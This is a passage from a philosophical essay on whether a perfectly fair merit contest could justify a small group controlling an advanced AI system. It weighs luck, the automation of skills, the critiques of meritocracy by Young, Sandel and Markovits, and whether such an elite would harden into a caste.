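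For the same reason, the widget factory case changes when the job is a controlling position. If the factory hires Daryl, his colleagues' prejudice means it makes fewer widgets. Suppose prejudice in an AI company led staff to withhold safety warnings from the ablest candidate after her appointment. Honouring her claim to the job would then put people outside the company at risk. The company should discipline the bigots, not give in to them, but it could not reasonably tell everyone else that the results don't matter. Merit may well justify a claim to pay or honours, and perhaps to ordinary jobs, but a claim to rule strangers needs some other basis, most obviously that able people will use the power well.

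### What a controlling position calls for

If we choose people to get good results, we need to know which abilities produce those results. The decisions AI companies made in 2026 required at least three. Understanding what a model could do took technical skill. Deciding from incomplete evidence whether its safeguards were good enough took judgement. People with that much power also need the restraint not to use it for their own ends or beyond its purpose.

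Technical skill is the easiest kind of merit to test. Selectors can find the best engineers by setting problems, examining past work and hiding the candidates' names. China used open, impartial examinations for its civil service from the Sui dynasty until the early twentieth century, partly replacing a system in which aristocrats and relatives controlled appointments.

Judgement can be tested in part. Selectors might ask candidates to put probabilities on hundreds of events and then check whether the things they called 80 percent likely happened about eight times in ten. This works for questions that come up often and have answers within months, but decisions to release a new kind of model are rare, and their outcomes are hard to interpret. A release that does no visible harm may have been safe or merely lucky, and if a company holds a model back, nobody finds out what would have happened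 had it been released. A candidate with a perfect forecasting record might still have no experience of the decisions that matter most.

Restraint is the hardest to test before appointment, because candidates don't yet have the power they might abuse. They also know that the selectors are watching, and a candidate who badly wants power has the most reason to behave well. Their conduct in earlier posts provides some evidence, but a board, a court or an electorate could usually stop them there, and someone who holds back for fear of dismissal looks like someone who holds back on principle. In the fair contest, the difference appears only after the winners take their seats, when no outside body can dismiss them. Francesco Patrizi, a fifteenth-century Italian writer, thought that only virtuous people could legitimately exercise political power, but he also designed institutions to stop rich and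 powerful families from corrupting the process.

Even perfect measurements would not produce a single ranking, because somebody has to decide how much each quality counts. Take two candidates with invented scores:

| Candidate | Technical skill | Judgement | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 85 | 85 |

If technical skill makes up 70 percent of the total and the other two qualities 15 percent each, A wins by 86 to 81.5. If all three count equally, B wins by about 83 to 75. Both contests would be open, unbiased and accurate. Selectors can identify the twelve ablest candidates only after someone has set the weights, and whoever sets them has a large say in who controls the system. Selectors will also be tempted to give technical skill the most weight simply because they can measure it.

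### Luck in a fair contest

The fair contest excludes measurement errors by assumption, but a real competition could not. Even a small amount of luck can change who wins when many people compete for very few places. The economist Robert Frank simulated this in *Success and Luck* (2016), giving each contestant a random score for skill and another for luck. Skill counted for 98 percent of the result and luck for 2 percent. The most skilled of 1,000 contestants won only 22 percent of the time, and the most skilled of 100,000 won 6 percent of the time, according to Financial Advisor.

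The most skilled person is less likely to win in a larger field because more rivals are nearly as good. Suppose that skill and luck scores are both spread evenly from 0 to 100, so that luck can change a final score by at most 2 points. About 20 people in a field of 1,000 have skill scores within roughly 2 points of the top, compared with about 2,000 in a field of 100,000. Among 2,000 close rivals, some will have almost perfect luck, so the most skilled person must also be very lucky to beat them all. On these assumptions, a direct calculation gives the most skilled person about a 28 percent chance of winning in the smaller field and a 3 percent chance in the larger one. Frank's figures differ because the percentages depend on how skill is spread, but they fall for the same reason.

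Having fewer places has a similar effect. With 100,000 contestants and the same even spread, about three quarters of the 1,000 most skilled people would win places if there were 1,000. If there were only twelve, on average about one of the twelve most skilled would get in. Selection can be nearly as severe in practice. NASA received more than 18,300 applications for its 2017 astronaut class, and 11 of the applicants later graduated, according to R-bloggers' *The Success Paradox* (2022). Luck plays a smaller part in a less selective contest. Significance, a statistics magazine, published a simulation in which 100,000 doctoral students compete for 450 professorships and luck counts for 5 percent. The winners averaged 92 out of 100 for merit and 69 for luck.

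This damages the winners' claim to deserve their seats more than it damages the case for selecting by ability. In the calculation with twelve seats, the winners have an average skill score above 99.9, so the public loses almost nothing when luck picks among the leading candidates. But a winner could hardly claim to have earned the difference between themselves and the person who came thirteenth. Miller accepts that luck within a performance, such as a fluke shot in a match, reduces what the performer deserves. The effect would be smaller if a few candidates were far better than everyone else, because no rivals would be close enough for luck to lift past them.

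### When AI does the work that qualified the winners

Luck also determines whether the abilities people have are the ones their society needs. Bruenig (2026), in *Will AI Destroy the Meritocracy?*, points out that strength and speed once made people productive, until machines took over much of the physical work and intelligence became the main sign of merit. He thinks AI could make intelligence less valuable in the same way. For a few dollars, it already does coding tasks that used to earn programmers large sums, and high intelligence might one day be worth as little as the ability to multiply four-digit numbers in one's head. People would then find it harder to believe that being clever entitles them to twenty times someone else's income. Bruenig welcomes this, but he doesn't claim to know how far AI will go, and he concedes that society might find another marker of merit and stay just as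 unequal.

Bruenig's argument depends on the labour market. A programmer's pay falls when customers can buy the same code for less. Nothing comparable reduces the power of someone who controls an AI system. If AI takes over most intellectual work, that person's decisions affect more people, even as the skills that won them the position lose their market value. Incomes could therefore become more equal, as he hopes, while authority became more concentrated.

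The economist Glenn Loury (2026), writing in the magazine UnHerd, asks whether AI will complement human intelligence or substitute for it. As a complement, it makes capable people more productive and widens their lead. For example, a top lawyer can search a vast body of case law and draft arguments faster while still deciding what matters. As a substitute, it does work that used to require unusual intelligence, so being clever gives less of an advantage. Loury compares this to eyeglasses, which stopped bad eyesight from excluding people from most work, even though they did not give everyone perfect sight. A nurse practitioner with diagnostic tools might make some judgements nearly as well as a specialist.

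Loury expects AI to act mainly as a complement in the near to medium term, and so to increase inequality at first. In Commonweal's *The Coming Hyper-Meritocracy*, Tom De Luca likewise expects AI to strengthen elites' appeal to merit as a justification for inequality. But Loury denies that the technology alone determines the outcome, since the same tool can amplify a well-trained person and replace a poorly trained one. He expects judgement to be the skill that remains valuable, including knowing when to rely on the machine and when to question it.

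There is evidence of both effects inside the AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own research in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The figures use a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude either led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work. None of the measured work reached AL5.

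More of the work of writing code has moved to AI. Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and the main constraint is now how fast people can review it. Some research judgement has also begun to shift. gentic.news, summarising a paper Anthropic published in June, reports that the best model's choice of the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. People were still better, according to the same summary, at choosing which problems matter and seeing when an approach has failed.

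These are Anthropic's measurements of itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, a figure it called very uncertain, and that researchers still used the models mostly as assistants. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish understood METR to have concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Outsiders can't check much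 of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

For now, people still direct the research, and the evidence fits Loury's case of AI as a complement to people better than his case of AI as a substitute. But the change within six months is large enough that this may not last. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and that OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

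### Whether a title based on ability lapses

Suppose that the twelve won their seats mainly for technical skill, and that five years later AI systems do all the technical work better than they can. The best reason for seating them was that their skill would lead to better decisions. Once the decisions no longer depend on their skill, that reason disappears, and so does their claim to hold power in preference to other people. They could keep the seats if they had deserved them as a runner deserves a medal. They may still be owed pay for past work, and perhaps notice or a pension if the rules promised it.

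The twelve might answer that AI has made them more capable than ever. A controller who works with the most advanced model may well make better decisions than any challenger without it. But Mulligan describes a man who inherits $10 million, invests it and receives half a million dollars a year. Mulligan says that the money contributes to the economy, but that the contribution is not the heir's. By his own theory, then, an official who outperforms her rivals because her seat gives her a better model has not shown more merit than they have. This advantage exists at Anthropic, where the company had not released the models behind the fastest progress. In a fair comparison, every challenger would need the same access as the controller.

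Automation may also remove only part of the job. If machines do the engineering, the holders still have to decide what the system is for, judge when to overrule it, and refrain from abusing it. The seats would require judgement and restraint, and the winners of an engineering contest might be poor choices. Society would have a reason to hold a new contest that weighs qualities differently, though the result would depend most on the quality that selectors are least able to test. If AI supplied the judgement as well, and any responsible adult could perform the remaining duties, there would be no ablest candidates to find. The seats would resemble Scanlon's example of a director whose job anybody could do, where fairness might require a lottery.

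## Three criticisms of meritocratic elites: Young, Sandel and Markovits

Three critics of meritocracy argue that choosing an elite by ability does harm even while its members' abilities are still useful, though they have different harms in mind. Michael Young, a British sociologist, feared that able people would form a class that nobody could challenge. Michael Sandel thinks that winning makes people arrogant and humiliates everyone else. Daniel Markovits, a law professor at Yale, argues that rich families have bought most of what passes for merit. These differences matter for the fair contest because equal schooling for every child would answer much of Markovits's complaint but worsen the problem Young feared.

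### Young's satire

*The Rise of the Meritocracy* (Young, 1958), a satire set in the Britain of 2033, brought the word "meritocracy" into general use. Its narrator, a sociologist who admires the meritocratic system, is writing an essay to explain why there have been riots. He traces the system to the 1870s, when Britain made schooling compulsory and the civil service began to recruit by competitive examination. Schools and then industry adopted the same principle. Tests replaced seniority, so a managing director whose abilities declined might finish his career as an office mechanic.

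The narrator defines merit as intelligence plus effort (I + E = M). Schools and test centres measure intelligence, and employers measure effort with time-and-motion studies. The formula leaves out restraint, and it leaves out judgement too unless intelligence tests can detect it. In 1988 a committee concludes that about a third of adults can no longer do any ordinary job, and by the end of the century more than ten million people are working as domestic servants. By 2033 the elite makes up 5 percent of the population.

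Accurate selection also changes what people can believe about themselves. In the narrator's account of 1950s Britain, some people rose by birth and others by ability, and almost everyone half believed in both principles. A boss who owed his post to his father could see that several of his subordinates would have done the job as well. A labourer could tell himself that he had never had a chance. By 2033, members of the elite know they earned their success, and people at the bottom have failed so many tests that they have "no ready buttress" for their self-regard.

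The narrator treats this as a problem of morale. He is relieved that schools have taught the lower classes to take pride in sport, that parents can pin their hopes on a clever grandchild, and that most people at the bottom are, in his opinion, too stupid to protest. Young himself seems to sympathize more with the Chelsea Manifesto, a declaration of 2009 that the narrator quotes to mock it. The manifesto calls for society to value kindness, courage and imagination as well as intelligence. It argues that nobody could then rank a scientist above a porter who was an admirable father, and that without a single ranking there could be no classes.

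Incomes in this Britain have been equal since 2005. The elite accepted the change because employers had begun to give its members houses, chauffeurs, servants and winters in Montego Bay as business expenses. The Populists, who lead the protests, say the union leaders can't see through this arrangement. The schools long ago moved the clever children of manual workers into the elite, so bargaining has become a battle of wits that the workers are bound to lose. Earlier reformers had considered sending one in ten of the cleverest people, chosen by ballot, into manual work to give that class able leaders again, but nobody pressed the idea.

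The crisis comes when right-wing Conservatives propose to make the elite openly hereditary. The Populists, an alliance between women of the elite and discontented workers, call a general strike for May 2034. The narrator expects a few days' strike and a week of disturbances, because he believes people without intelligent leaders are never more than a rabble. He plans to listen to the speeches at Peterloo, in Manchester, where in 1819 cavalry charged a crowd demanding parliamentary reform. The publishers add in a footnote that he died there before he could correct the proofs.

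Young (2001) dropped the irony in *Down with meritocracy*, a Guardian article he wrote after the prime minister, Tony Blair, had begun using his word as praise. Young thought it "good sense" to appoint individuals on their merit. He objected when people with merit of one particular kind "harden into a new social class without room in it for others". Labour's 1945 cabinet, he pointed out, included Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, who had left school at 11 to work on a farm, and Herbert Morrison, the deputy prime minister, who had started as an errand boy. Blair's ministers, by contrast, came largely from the educated elite. Young concluded that working people no longer had people like themselves to represent them, and that many had stopped voting as a result. He asked for higher income taxes on the rich and for stronger local government, which would train ordinary people for national politics.

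Two cabinets are not much evidence, and turnout can fall for many reasons. Young's son Toby also thinks the forecast failed. In *Lulled by the celebritariat* (2008), he argues that Britain got a class of celebrities instead of the educational elite his father predicted.

Young's claim about smugness also needs revising. He wrote in 2001 that meritocrats can be far smugger than people who knew they had risen through nepotism. But hereditary aristocrats were not known for self-doubt. The narrator of Young's book says that nobody challenged blood as a title to power in feudal times, and he finds self-doubt among the well-born only in the period when birth and merit competed. The book therefore supports a more general claim than the article does, that an elite stops doubting itself when everyone accepts the standard that put it in power, whether that standard is birth or merit. This makes the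 fair contest a hard case, because we designed it so that nobody could fault the selection.

In *The Aristocracy of Talent* (2021), a history of meritocracy, Adrian Wooldridge, the political editor of The Economist, defends the tradition that Young satirized. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Saving Meritocracy*, that merit is central to modern civilization and that its critics are being careless with it, as others have been with democracy. Mounk thinks the debate confuses some successful people's belief that they deserve all their good fortune with the much older principle of giving the most important positions to the people who will perform best in them. Young accepted the principle, so he and Wooldridge disagree less than it seems. Wooldridge can show that merit is a better way to fill high posts than inheritance or patronage, but Young could accept this and still object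 to letting one ranking decide so much else about people's lives.

### Sandel on pride and humiliation

Sandel brings the argument to recent American politics in *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020). His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Politicians promise that anyone who works hard can rise as far as their talent will take them.
2. People who believe the promise conclude that those who rose did it by themselves and deserve what they have.
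3. By the same reasoning, people who did not rise deserve their position too.
4. The winners therefore look down on the losers, and the losers resent the winners while half suspecting that the winners are right.

Sandel thinks the second step is a mistake even where opportunities are equal. He holds, as Rawls did, that people owe their talents largely to luck, and that living in a society that prizes those talents is also luck. In a 2026 conversation with the economist Daron Acemoglu, published in Spanish as *Recuperar la democracia del mercado*, he gave the example of the basketball players LeBron James and Stephen Curry. They might have been just as gifted in Renaissance Italy, but they would have earned much less because Italians then cared more about frescoes than basketball. Sandel added that he would want a well-qualified surgeon for an operation, and that merit is a better basis for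 allocating roles than hereditary privilege or cronyism. But he thinks a fully realized meritocracy would corrode the common good.

Sandel's main complaint is therefore about esteem. He distinguishes distributive justice, which concerns income and wealth, from contributive justice, which concerns the recognition people get for what they contribute. Acemoglu suggested that even a 50 percent tax on technology billionaires' incomes would not dispel the idea that their success makes them superior, and Sandel agreed. A society could tax its money managers heavily and still honour them far more than its teachers and carers.

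Sandel cites surveys in Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium as evidence that people without degrees face contempt. University graduates showed more bias against people with little education than against other groups that commonly face prejudice, and the less educated respondents did not seem to reject this low opinion of themselves. Sandel calls the bias "credentialism" and "the last acceptable prejudice". It affects a great many people, since a review of the book in The New Republic points out that only about a third of Americans had a degree. Meanwhile, governments told workers whose factories had closed that better education was the answer to inequality. Sandel suggests that the revolt Young imagined for 2034 came eighteen years early, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump.

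The survey evidence for the claim about contempt is stronger than the election evidence for the claim about revolt. Many of the voters without degrees had also lost secure jobs or seen their towns decline, so it's hard to tell how much of their anger came from being looked down on. In Commonweal, the political scientist Tom De Luca points to twelve years of interviews by the sociologist Arlie Russell Hochschild in Louisiana and Kentucky. She met people who longed for pride but felt shame, and who found relief from that shame in supporting Trump. This fits Sandel's view that esteem matters in politics. But they were also mourning the loss of a blue-collar way of life, and that loss might shame people even in a country where nobody believed in meritocracy.

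Someone could also accept Sandel's complaint and try to correct the elite's attitude without changing how its members are selected. A champion can win fairly and still give her teachers most of the credit. The schools in Young's book try something like this. They teach the elite humility by reminding its members how small human achievements are beside the wonders of nature, but the narrator admits that relations with the lower classes have remained poor.

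Sandel proposes a partial lottery for university admissions. More than 40,000 people may apply to Harvard or Stanford for about 2,000 places. Admissions officers would remove the applicants who could not do well there, which might leave 20,000 or 30,000, and then draw the entering class at random. Merit would serve as a threshold, and the university would no longer rank the applicants above it. Students would find it harder to believe that they had earned their places alone, and teenagers might be under less pressure to build a flawless record. But a lottery would do little for people who never apply to such universities. And if employers still treated a Harvard degree as a mark of superiority, the lottery's winners would still enjoy the esteem that worries Sandel.

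### Experts in government

The Tyranny of Merit also criticizes how meritocracy distributes power. According to the review in The New Republic, Sandel thinks that governing well takes "practical wisdom and civic virtue" and doubts that universities develop these qualities or that examinations detect them. President Harry Truman had no degree, and seven of the ministers in the British cabinet of 1945 had been coal miners. Harry Hopkins, Franklin Roosevelt's chief deputy in the New Deal, was a social worker from Iowa. These cases show that people without elite qualifications can govern well, though not that highly educated people govern worse. Roosevelt himself went to Harvard. The cases still give reason to doubt that ranking people by academic ability also ranks them by fitness to rule.

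This complaint now also arises over AI. Project Syndicate published the conversation in English as *Reclaiming Democracy From the Market* (Sandel and Acemoglu, 2026). It introduced the piece by warning that AI is concentrating power "in fewer and fewer hands", and listed technology companies' tightening grip on the public sphere among the topics. According to the Berggruen Institute's summary, *Michael Sandel Interview in Project Syndicate*, the two men trace political disillusionment to economic inequality and the dominance of market values as well as technology, and many citizens feel shut out of economic and political decisions. Someone who feels shut out would not be satisfied to learn that the decision-makers are very able.

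In Commonweal, De Luca extends Sandel's argument about humiliation to people who did well at school. He expects AI to create a "hyper-meritocracy" that narrows success to a tiny elite. American politicians of both parties have promised that education and hard work would bring success, and De Luca asks what will happen if that promise proves hollow even for graduates. He cites Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who worries that half of entry-level white-collar jobs in fields such as law, finance and consulting are at risk. De Luca predicts a new populist revolt against both the heads of the AI industry and the ideal of meritocracy.

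It is less clear that unemployed graduates would feel humiliated in the way Sandel describes. A graduate who followed all the advice and then lost her job to a machine would have a good excuse, and so would her classmates. That excuse would restore the protection for their self-respect that, in Young's account, accurate testing took away. This is closer to Bruenig's expectation that AI will make it harder to justify inequality by intelligence. Sandel and Bruenig could both be right if the few remaining winners believed in merit more firmly than ever and the rest of the country stopped believing in it.

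### Markovits on elite schools and elite jobs

Markovits's argument is mainly about money and training. He made it at length in *The Meritocracy Trap* (2019) and restated it in a shorter essay. *The Human Resource Curse* describes a loop. Highly paid parents buy their children an education that nobody else can afford, and this wins the children the best jobs. Once there, they change their industries so that people with that education are needed even more. Their pay rises, and they can spend still more on their own children.

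A good deal of data supports the first half of the loop. Elite private schools in the United States spend about $75,000 a year on each student, compared with about $15,000 at an average public school. Rich families also spend more outside school, on things like tutors and music lessons, and the gap between what they and poor families spent on each child grew from about $2,500 a year in 1972 to $7,500 in 2005. On the SAT, the main test for university admission, children from families with incomes above $200,000 score about 250 points higher than middle-class children, who score only about 125 points higher than poor children. At the 150 or so most competitive colleges, students from the richest quarter of households outnumber those from each of the two middle quarters by about six to one.

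His evidence for the second half consists mostly of examples. Banks once employed many loan officers, people of middling skill who judged whether each borrower could repay a mortgage. Finance specialists then invented derivatives that let banks issue loans without that judgement, which made the loan officers unnecessary and the specialists extremely valuable. Management consultants likewise reorganized companies to do without middle managers, so that more depended on the executives at the top. Between 1982 and 2017 the share of American jobs done by workers of middling skill fell by nearly a quarter, while the share done by the most highly skilled grew by about a third. Over a slightly longer period, the gaps in pay grew too:

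| Pay compared | 1960s | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist and nurse | 4 times | Nearly 8 times |
| Law firm partner and legal secretary | 5 times | 40 times |
| Chief executive and production worker | 20 times | 300 times |
| Head of a leading bank and bank teller | 50 times | Over 1,000 times |

If Markovits is right about the second half of the loop, we would expect these trends, but they do not show that elites caused them. Cheaper computers or foreign competition could also have eliminated mid-level jobs, regardless of who ran the banks. The first half of the loop would remain a problem either way.

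### The dispute over top incomes

Markovits needs to show that the rich now live mainly by working, because his theory explains high wages and not inherited fortunes. The top 1 percent of American households received about 10 percent of national income in 1970 and almost 20 percent in 2012. He attributes three quarters of this rise to labour income, such as salaries and bonuses, and the rest to income from capital, such as dividends and rent.

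The three quarters is a remainder. On the high estimates, capital's share of national income rose by between 7 and 8 percentage points over the period. Markovits reasons that the top 1 percent by income own less than a third of the country's wealth, so they can have received at most a third of that increase, which he gives as 2.4 points. Their total share rose by about 10 points, and he assigns the rest to labour. (A third of 8 is nearer 2.7, but the difference is small.)

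The calculation leaves out any change in who owns the capital, which could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that capital's share of national income rises from 25 to 33 percent. If the top 1 percent own a third of all capital throughout, their income from it rises from about 8.3 to 11 percent of national income, or 2.7 points, which is close to Markovits's figure. If they start with a quarter of the capital and end with a third, it rises from 6.25 to 11 percent, or almost 5 points. That would be half of the total increase, even with the figures he relies on unchanged.

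Critics also dispute what Markovits counts as labour. In his book he says that eight of the ten richest Americans got their wealth as compensation for entrepreneurial or managerial work, paid in founder's stock or partnership shares. The New Republic's review calls this analysis "idiosyncratic, to say the least", and objects that Markovits treats the owners of companies as workers and so loses sight of the conflict between owners and the people they employ. When a company's value rises, a founder's shares gain from everything its employees do. Markovits also cites a narrower estimate by the economists Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, who still put labour at more than half of top incomes. They found that the profits of private firms fell by about three quarters after the owner retired or died early, which suggests that those owners' work had produced much of the profit.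 So Markovits is probably right that the American rich are mostly not idle heirs, but his figure for the rise since 1970 is much less secure.

For AI companies, how we classify founder's stock affects more than income. Shares can carry votes, and a founder who holds enough of them can decide who runs the company. Even if we call her shares wages, we would still have to ask why wages should include control over other people.

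### Whether the merit is a sham

Markovits concludes that what people call merit is "actually a sham", for two different reasons. The first is that preparation is unequal. A student who scores well after years of expensive tutoring has an advantage that other children could have had if their families had been able to pay. The second is that elite skills are valuable only because society is so unequal. A talent for structuring derivatives is worth a fortune in an economy that finance specialists have reorganized around themselves, but might be worth very little elsewhere.

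Neither reason shows that the skills are fake. The tutored student may really be better at mathematics, just as the well-fed warriors in Williams's example were stronger. The New Republic points out that Markovits wavers on this. He begins his book by calling merit a sham, but later criticizes progressives for attacking the idea of merit when they should be attacking meritocrats. He also admires how hard and how well the elite works. He would be more consistent if he said that the elite's ability is real but its claim to have won that ability in a fair competition is a sham.

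Wooldridge's defence is strongest against the complaint about preparation. If rich parents have bought their children an advantage, the obvious response is to make the contest fair, and Wooldridge wants more meritocracy, with better ways of finding able children in poor families. Markovits has no reason to resist that in principle, but it would cost a great deal, and he thinks the United States is moving the other way. The top 1 percent there take 1.5 to 2 times as large a share of income as in Britain, France or Germany, so his findings may not yet apply to other rich countries.

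### Which complaints survive the fair contest

The winners of the fair contest had the same schooling and care as everyone else, so they can't have got their seats through bought preparation. The other complaints need separate treatment, depending on whether they concern pay, esteem or power:

| Complaint | Kind of merit | What it concerns | Does equal preparation answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich parents buy qualifications (Markovits) | Sham | Pay and access to posts | Yes |
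| Elites reshape work to need their own skills (Markovits) | Real skill, inflated value | Pay and power | No |
| People at the bottom have no excuse (Young) | Real | Esteem | No, it removes the excuse |
| Winners look down on losers (Sandel) | Real | Esteem | No |
| Ordinary people lose their ablest leaders (Young) | Real | Power | No |
| Experts lack practical wisdom and civic virtue (Sandel) | Real, but the wrong kind | Power | Only if the contest tests for these |

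The complaints about esteem are strongest, in principle, when the contest is fair, because the candidate who came thirteenth can't blame her school and the winners can truthfully say that nobody cheated. But a contest for twelve seats could hardly humiliate a whole population. Young's Britain grades everyone, and the grade affects where people live, what work they do and whom they marry. Someone who fails to win one of the twelve seats learns only that at least twelve people are better at one unusual job. Losing would hurt much more if the same ranking also decided who got other good things in life, but the fair contest as described doesn't require that.

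Pride is more dangerous, since twelve conceited people could do great harm if they controlled the most capable AI system. Someone who believes she deserves her power may see little reason to listen to people who lost or never competed. Sandel's surveys do not show this, because they cover what graduates think of other people, not how powerful people behave. Elected leaders can be conceited too, so the risk is a better argument for letting someone overrule the twelve than for choosing less able people. Sandel's lottery could help a little. If selectors drew the twelve at random from the 2,000 best candidates, the winners would be almost as able and would know they had been lucky, but they would have the same power.

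Suppose that the twelve earn the average wage, without the servants and chauffeurs of Young's elite, and that nobody outside the building knows their names. Nobody has reason to resent their pay, and nobody feels inferior to them. They still decide what the system is for and who may use it, so any remaining complaint must be about their power.

Young's fear about the loss of able leaders applies only partly to a group of twelve. In his Britain the elite absorbs everyone clever enough to challenge it, but twelve seats would leave out thousands of people almost as able as the winners. These people could understand what the twelve were doing and explain it to everyone else, but only if they worked elsewhere and had access to comparable models. If the twelve hired most of them and kept the best models private, the public would be like the union leaders in Young's book, bargaining with opponents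 they could not follow. Even a critic who understood everything could not make the twelve change their minds, because no outside body can overrule them.

Markovits's complaint about innovation still applies, and especially directly. Finance specialists had to reorganize an industry before it relied more on their skills, whereas the twelve decide how to train the system. They might build one that only a highly trained engineer can supervise when they could have built one that an ordinary official can. They could do this without selfish motives, since people easily design things for users like themselves. Society would then seem to need exactly their talents, and would have a reason to select for them again when it next filled the seats.

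If the selectors knew how to test for practical wisdom and civic virtue, they could meet part of Sandel's objection to experts. He also has an objection that no test could meet. The New Republic attributes to him the civic republican view that the purpose of politics is for the members of a community to work out together what they value and then pursue it. Twelve wise and modest people might choose the same uses for AI that the public would have chosen after a long argument. On Sandel's view, the public would still have lost the chance to work out its values together, which good decisions can't replace.

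## Whether a perfectly fair contest would produce a caste

The fair contest would not immediately create a caste, because the selectors ignore who a candidate's parents are. But Young predicted that people chosen for their ability would later become a closed class. The twelve winners' children might keep winning the seats, but ability does not pass from parent to child reliably enough to keep a dozen seats in the same families. The twelve could also stop holding contests, which would not depend on their children's ability, and advanced AI might remove one of the main obstacles to doing so.

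### Three tests of caste

In a caste society, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, birth fixes each person's place in the hierarchy. Equality of opportunity is opposed to that, but not to hierarchy itself. On this definition a fair contest could never produce a caste, since birth decides nothing in it. But a group can shut other people out without using birth to do it, so it is more informative to apply three separate tests:

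1. Inheritance: members' children usually become members.
2. Breadth: members rank above other people in many areas of life, such as wealth, politics, marriage and public esteem.
3. Closure: outsiders can't get in, however able they are.

| Group | Inheritance | Breadth | Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caste | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Hereditary aristocracy | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though a monarch may ennoble outsiders |
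| Class | Often, but no rule requires it | Mainly wealth and work | No |
| Elite | Not necessarily | One field is enough | Not necessarily |

"Aristocracy" originally meant rule by the best, and in that sense the twelve are already aristocrats. Today the word usually refers to families with hereditary rank. Chess grandmasters are an elite but not a caste, because they outrank others only at chess and anyone who plays well enough can join them. On their first day the twelve are much like grandmasters, except that their field is control of AI, so their decisions affect far more people than a grandmaster's do.

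### The warrior society with everyone well fed

In *The Idea of Equality*, Bernard Williams imagines a warrior society in which reformers begin to select a prestigious class by a test of strength, but rich families still win nearly every place because the poor are undernourished. He has the rich reply that they exclude people only for being weak, not for being poor, and that it is unfortunate that the poor are also weak. He thinks most people would find this reply feeble, since everyone knows that poverty causes the weakness and that the society could do something about it. He calls such disadvantages "curable" and argues that we should regard them as part of what a society does to a child, not as part of the child. He made the same complaint about the examination English children took at eleven, in which children from professional homes did better than working-class children.

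In Williams's story, the warriors pass the test of inheritance and, in practice, the test of closure. Suppose the reformers feed every child equally well from before birth. Strong candidates appear in every district, so the class is no longer closed to the poor. Inheritance weakens but doesn't vanish, because strong parents still tend to have strong children. Breadth may not change. Williams mentions only the warriors' prestige, but if they also had the best land and the first choice of marriage partners, better food for the poor would not take those privileges away.

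Williams also asks whether a society should stop at correcting upbringing. He imagines that a difference in brain constitution remains after every other disadvantage is gone, and that an operation could remove it but only rich parents can pay for it. The rich children would then really be more able, but it seems that the poor ones would not have had an equal opportunity. The boundary between natural talent and upbringing therefore depends on what a society can change. If everything about a person could be changed, Williams says, equality of opportunity and absolute equality would seem to coincide.

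He doubted that thorough equality of opportunity would work in practice, because parents want their children to have a position at least as good as their own. One generation of fairly chosen warriors could also keep their places more directly, by cancelling the next competition. They carry the weapons, so nobody else would be strong enough to make them hold it.

### Herrnstein's argument

The Harvard psychologist Richard Herrnstein argued that equal upbringing would strengthen inheritance. In an article on intelligence testing in The Atlantic, Herrnstein (1971) reasoned as follows, stating the first three steps as conditions:

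1. People inherit differences in mental ability.
2. Success requires those abilities.
3. Earnings and prestige depend on success.
4. Therefore social standing will depend to some extent on inherited differences.

The article also discussed average differences in test scores between racial groups. According to a review by Scarr-Salapatek (1972), Herrnstein thought the causes of those differences had not been determined. His four steps are about individuals and do not depend on that discussion.

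For the second step, Herrnstein relied partly on a study by the psychologist Lewis Terman, who followed more than 1,600 high-scoring California schoolchildren for 40 years. The Harvard Crimson reported that the children went on to have extraordinarily successful lives, which Herrnstein took as clear evidence that IQ tests have predictive power. But a study that follows only high scorers can't show that people need a high score to succeed.

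Herrnstein's predictions went further than his conclusion, which he qualified with "to some extent". Time reported his view that equal education and unrestricted mobility would lead to hereditary castes. He believed the process was well under way. *A Public Statement on the Herrnstein Controversy* (Neal, Putnam and colleagues, 1972) quotes him as writing that "we have been living with an inherited stratification of our society for some time". According to Scarr-Salapatek, he expected better environments to make class differences in IQ even more heritable.

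He was right that equal environments raise heritability, which is the share of the variation among people that comes from genetic differences. In an invented example, genes account for 50 units of the variation in ability, family upbringing for 30 and individual accidents for 20, so heritability is 50 percent. If equal schooling and care eliminate the 30 units from upbringing, genes account for 50 of the remaining 70, and heritability rises to about 71 percent. It rises because upbringing no longer makes people differ, even though genes have the same effect as before.

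Ability is more genetic in the equal society, but children can still resemble their parents less. An able parent passes on half of their genes in either society, but only in the unequal one do they also pass on the advantages of their home. The correlation between parents' and children's scores measures the resemblance. It is 1 if a parent's score predicts the child's exactly and 0 if it doesn't help predict it. On the simplest assumptions, that couples pair off at random and home advantages pass on in full, the correlation falls from 0.55 in the unequal society to 0.36 in the equal one.

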